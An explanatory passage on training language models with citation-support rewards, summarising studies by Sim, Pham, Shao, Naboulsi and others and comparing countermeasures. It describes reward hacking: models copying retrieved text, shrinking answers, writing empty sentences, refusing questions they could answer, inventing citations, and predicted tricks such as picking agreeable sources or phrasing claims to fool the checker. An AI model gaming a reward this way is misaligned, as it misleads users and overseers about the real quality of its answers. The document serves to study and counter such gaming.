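In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), Sim, Pala and colleagues combine correctness and citation support in one reward. A statement that contains the expected answer earns 0.5 points. It earns another 0.5 if an entailment check finds that its citation supports it, and loses 0.5 if not. A statement without the expected answer earns nothing, whatever it cites. Correct formatting earns further points, and a second stage of training rewards the model for refusing questions that the documents can't answer.

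Under this rule, "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1932" earns 1 point with a link to a page that gives 1932, and nothing with a link to page 1, which gives 1931. "It opened in 1931" earns nothing even though page 1 supports it. This is a good property, but the rule requires a list of correct answers for the training questions.

Models that reason before answering gained an average of 11.3 points in citation score and 8.0 in correctness. The results were worse for models that had already learned from GPT-4's answers. The table shows the average change when four such models were then trained on the reward.

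| Question set | Citation score | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA | +4.8 | −6.7 |
| QAMPARI (questions with a list of answers) | −6.6 | −14.8 |
| ELI5 | +12.2 | +0.6 |

Sim and colleagues suggest that the strict reward made the models cautious, so they gave one or two safe answers when the documents contained more. They also note that the correctness score requires an exact match, so a change in formatting can count as an error. Answering too many questions may also have contributed on QAMPARI, where the models went from answering 33 percent of the questions to 49 percent, although the documents contained an answer to only 29.5 percent.

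Two other projects use a language model as the judge. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains research agents with this citation reward:

reward = 0.6 × average citation F1 + 0.4 × formatting score

An answer with perfect formatting and no supporting citations would therefore still earn 0.4. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, reward answers for citation recall, precision and format, and for meeting a list of criteria for each question. Training raised their model's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, and its score on one that grades citations as well as content from 72.3 to 88.3. Here citations and general quality improved together, but the gains come from all the rewards combined, so they don't show what the citation reward contributed.

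### How the score rises without better answers

The clearest evidence of gaming comes from Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. They used the simplest possible reward, which needs no list of correct answers:

reward = sentences that the retrieved passages support ÷ all sentences

The checker, Bespoke MiniCheck with a threshold of 0.5, compared each sentence with all the passages, so the reward measured whether the passages supported the sentence, not whether its links were in the right place. The table shows the results of training Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, and testing it on ASQA. An "empty" sentence is one that the checker accepts after reading only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

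| Training | Reward | Text copied from the passages | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Reward, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Reward, with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

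The model trained on the reward alone scored almost perfectly, but its answers shrank to one or two short copied sentences. Each penalty stopped one shortcut but led to another. For example, the model penalized for copying declined to answer almost two thirds of the questions.

Pham and colleagues explain the copying with a short formula:

reward = a + r × (c − a)

Here a is the share of the model's own sentences that the passages support, c is the same share for copied sentences, and r is the proportion of sentences that are copied. In a set of human-labeled responses, 12.2 percent of the model's own sentences and 1.9 percent of copied ones were unsupported, so a is 87.8 percent and c is 98.1 percent. If the proportion of copied sentences rises from 40 to 70 percent, the reward rises from 91.9 to 95.0, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable. Liu and colleagues saw the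 same link between copying and accurate citations in Bing Chat, but nobody had shown that training caused it there.

GRPO makes this worse because it gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. In samples from the untrained models, it would have reinforced 72.0 percent of the copied sentences it affected, 75.5 percent of the supported sentences the model had written itself, and even 58.8 percent of the empty sentences.

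A judge's instructions can also encourage copying. The prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* describes full support as the statement and the source text being "almost identical", so a fair paraphrase could lose points. The prompt alone doesn't show whether the trained model copied more as a result.

So far, researchers have directly observed copying, shortening, empty sentences and refusals in models trained on a support score. Two other shortcuts are mostly predicted rather than observed.

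The first is choosing sources to suit the claim. A model could decide on an answer and then search for a page that agrees, and a reward for support would score this as highly as an honest search. GopherCite and WebGPT quoted misleading pages, but their researchers didn't measure whether training made this more frequent. Nakano and colleagues expect the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions.

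The second is wording that exploits the checker's mistakes. Suppose a model trains against the invented checker above until every claim passes. If the model had stopped making the claims that the checker rejects, about 1.8 percent of its claims would still be unsupported. If it had reworded them until they passed, for example by burying the false detail in a long sentence, the share could still be 8 percent. The sensitivity measured before training would no longer apply, because the checker would miss all the remaining errors. Developers therefore need to validate the checker again on the trained model's answers.

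Even a flawed checker is probably better than a reward that only counts links. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, built a scorer that used only surface features of citations. The scorer compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It rated the post-trained models' answers higher 86 percent of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. But the share of invented citations rose from 4.8 percent before post-training to 56.7 percent after it. Naboulsi doesn't claim that rewards caused the increase, since the models may have been following the instruction to provide sources.

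### Countermeasures

Each countermeasure works against some shortcuts and misses others.

| Countermeasure | Copying | Short or empty answers | One-sided choice of sources | Wording that exploits the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only supported sentences that the model wrote itself | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
| Second checker, not used in training | No | No | No | Yes, if its mistakes differ |
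| People check a sample for support | No | No | Only if they read beyond the cited pages | Yes |
| Separate correctness score | If the copied text misses the answer | Yes | If the sources lead to a wrong answer | Partly |
| Penalty for omitted content | Partly | Yes | If the list includes opposing evidence | No |

Pham and colleagues propose rewarding a sentence only if it is not mostly copied, adds information beyond the question, and is supported by the passages. Their method also compares individual sentences rather than whole answers, so a copied sentence gains nothing from appearing in a good answer. They tested four models on five question sets. In the median case, the error rate of the models' own sentences fell by 38 percent and the number of supported sentences they wrote rose by 46 percent. On ASQA, the share of expected answers stayed within one point of the original.

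The copying test looks for matching words, so a close paraphrase passes, although the trained models wrote fewer close paraphrases in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The trained models refused less often, even when the passages contained no answer and they should have refused. The refusal reward that Sim and colleagues use might help, but nobody has tested it with this method. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models behind commercial search tools.

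Pham and colleagues scored the trained models with two checkers not used in training. One rated more of the models' own sentences as supported in all 20 combinations, and the other did so in 19. This suggests that the models hadn't merely learned to write sentences the training checker would accept. But one of the two was an earlier MiniCheck model, so it may miss some of the same errors as the Bespoke version used in training. Scores from their main judge, Gemma 4 31B, are better evidence because it comes from a different model family.

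A second checker can't detect copying, however. It will agree that a copied sentence has support, because it does.

Human annotators checked answers to 250 ELI5 questions and found that 33.2 percent of sentences were unsupported before training with the new reward and 24.8 percent after it. That relative improvement is smaller than the one measured with the automatic judge in most settings, but it confirms, without relying on an automatic checker, that unsupported sentences became less common. In ALCE's best-of-four experiment, automatic scores rose more than human ones, which is another reason to have humans check the results.

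Annotators can also compare whole answers. Spot checks for support alone would still have passed GopherCite's answer about Red Bull. In 75 pairs, annotators preferred the new method's answer 22 times and the original model's 12 times, with the rest tied. The difference could be due to chance.

**A separate correctness score** revealed the worst result in the table above. A developer who watched only the reward would have picked the model that mostly copied. Including correctness in the reward isn't enough. Sim and colleagues did that, and correctness still fell on two of their three question sets. The score should come from questions the model never trained on, and a drop should count against the model even if its citations improve.

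**A penalty for omitted content.** Shao and colleagues use criteria that, in part, penalize omissions. A language model reads the search results and answers from several attempts at a question, then writes criteria for a good answer. A second model gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion, and the reward is the weighted total. For the truck driver's question about the Harrow Bridge, one criterion could be that the answer mentions the temporary 7.5-tonne limit. An answer that left it out would lose points even if all its citations were sound. Other criteria subtract points, which the researchers say can suppress behavior such as copying retrieved text.

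They don't report how much this reduces omissions, and their procedure can miss an omission that every answer shares. To keep the list short, the program removes any newly added criterion on which all the answers in a group score the same. If every answer left out the weight limit, the program would remove the criterion for it. The criteria written before training stay in place, so a developer who cares about a particular omission should include a criterion for it among them.
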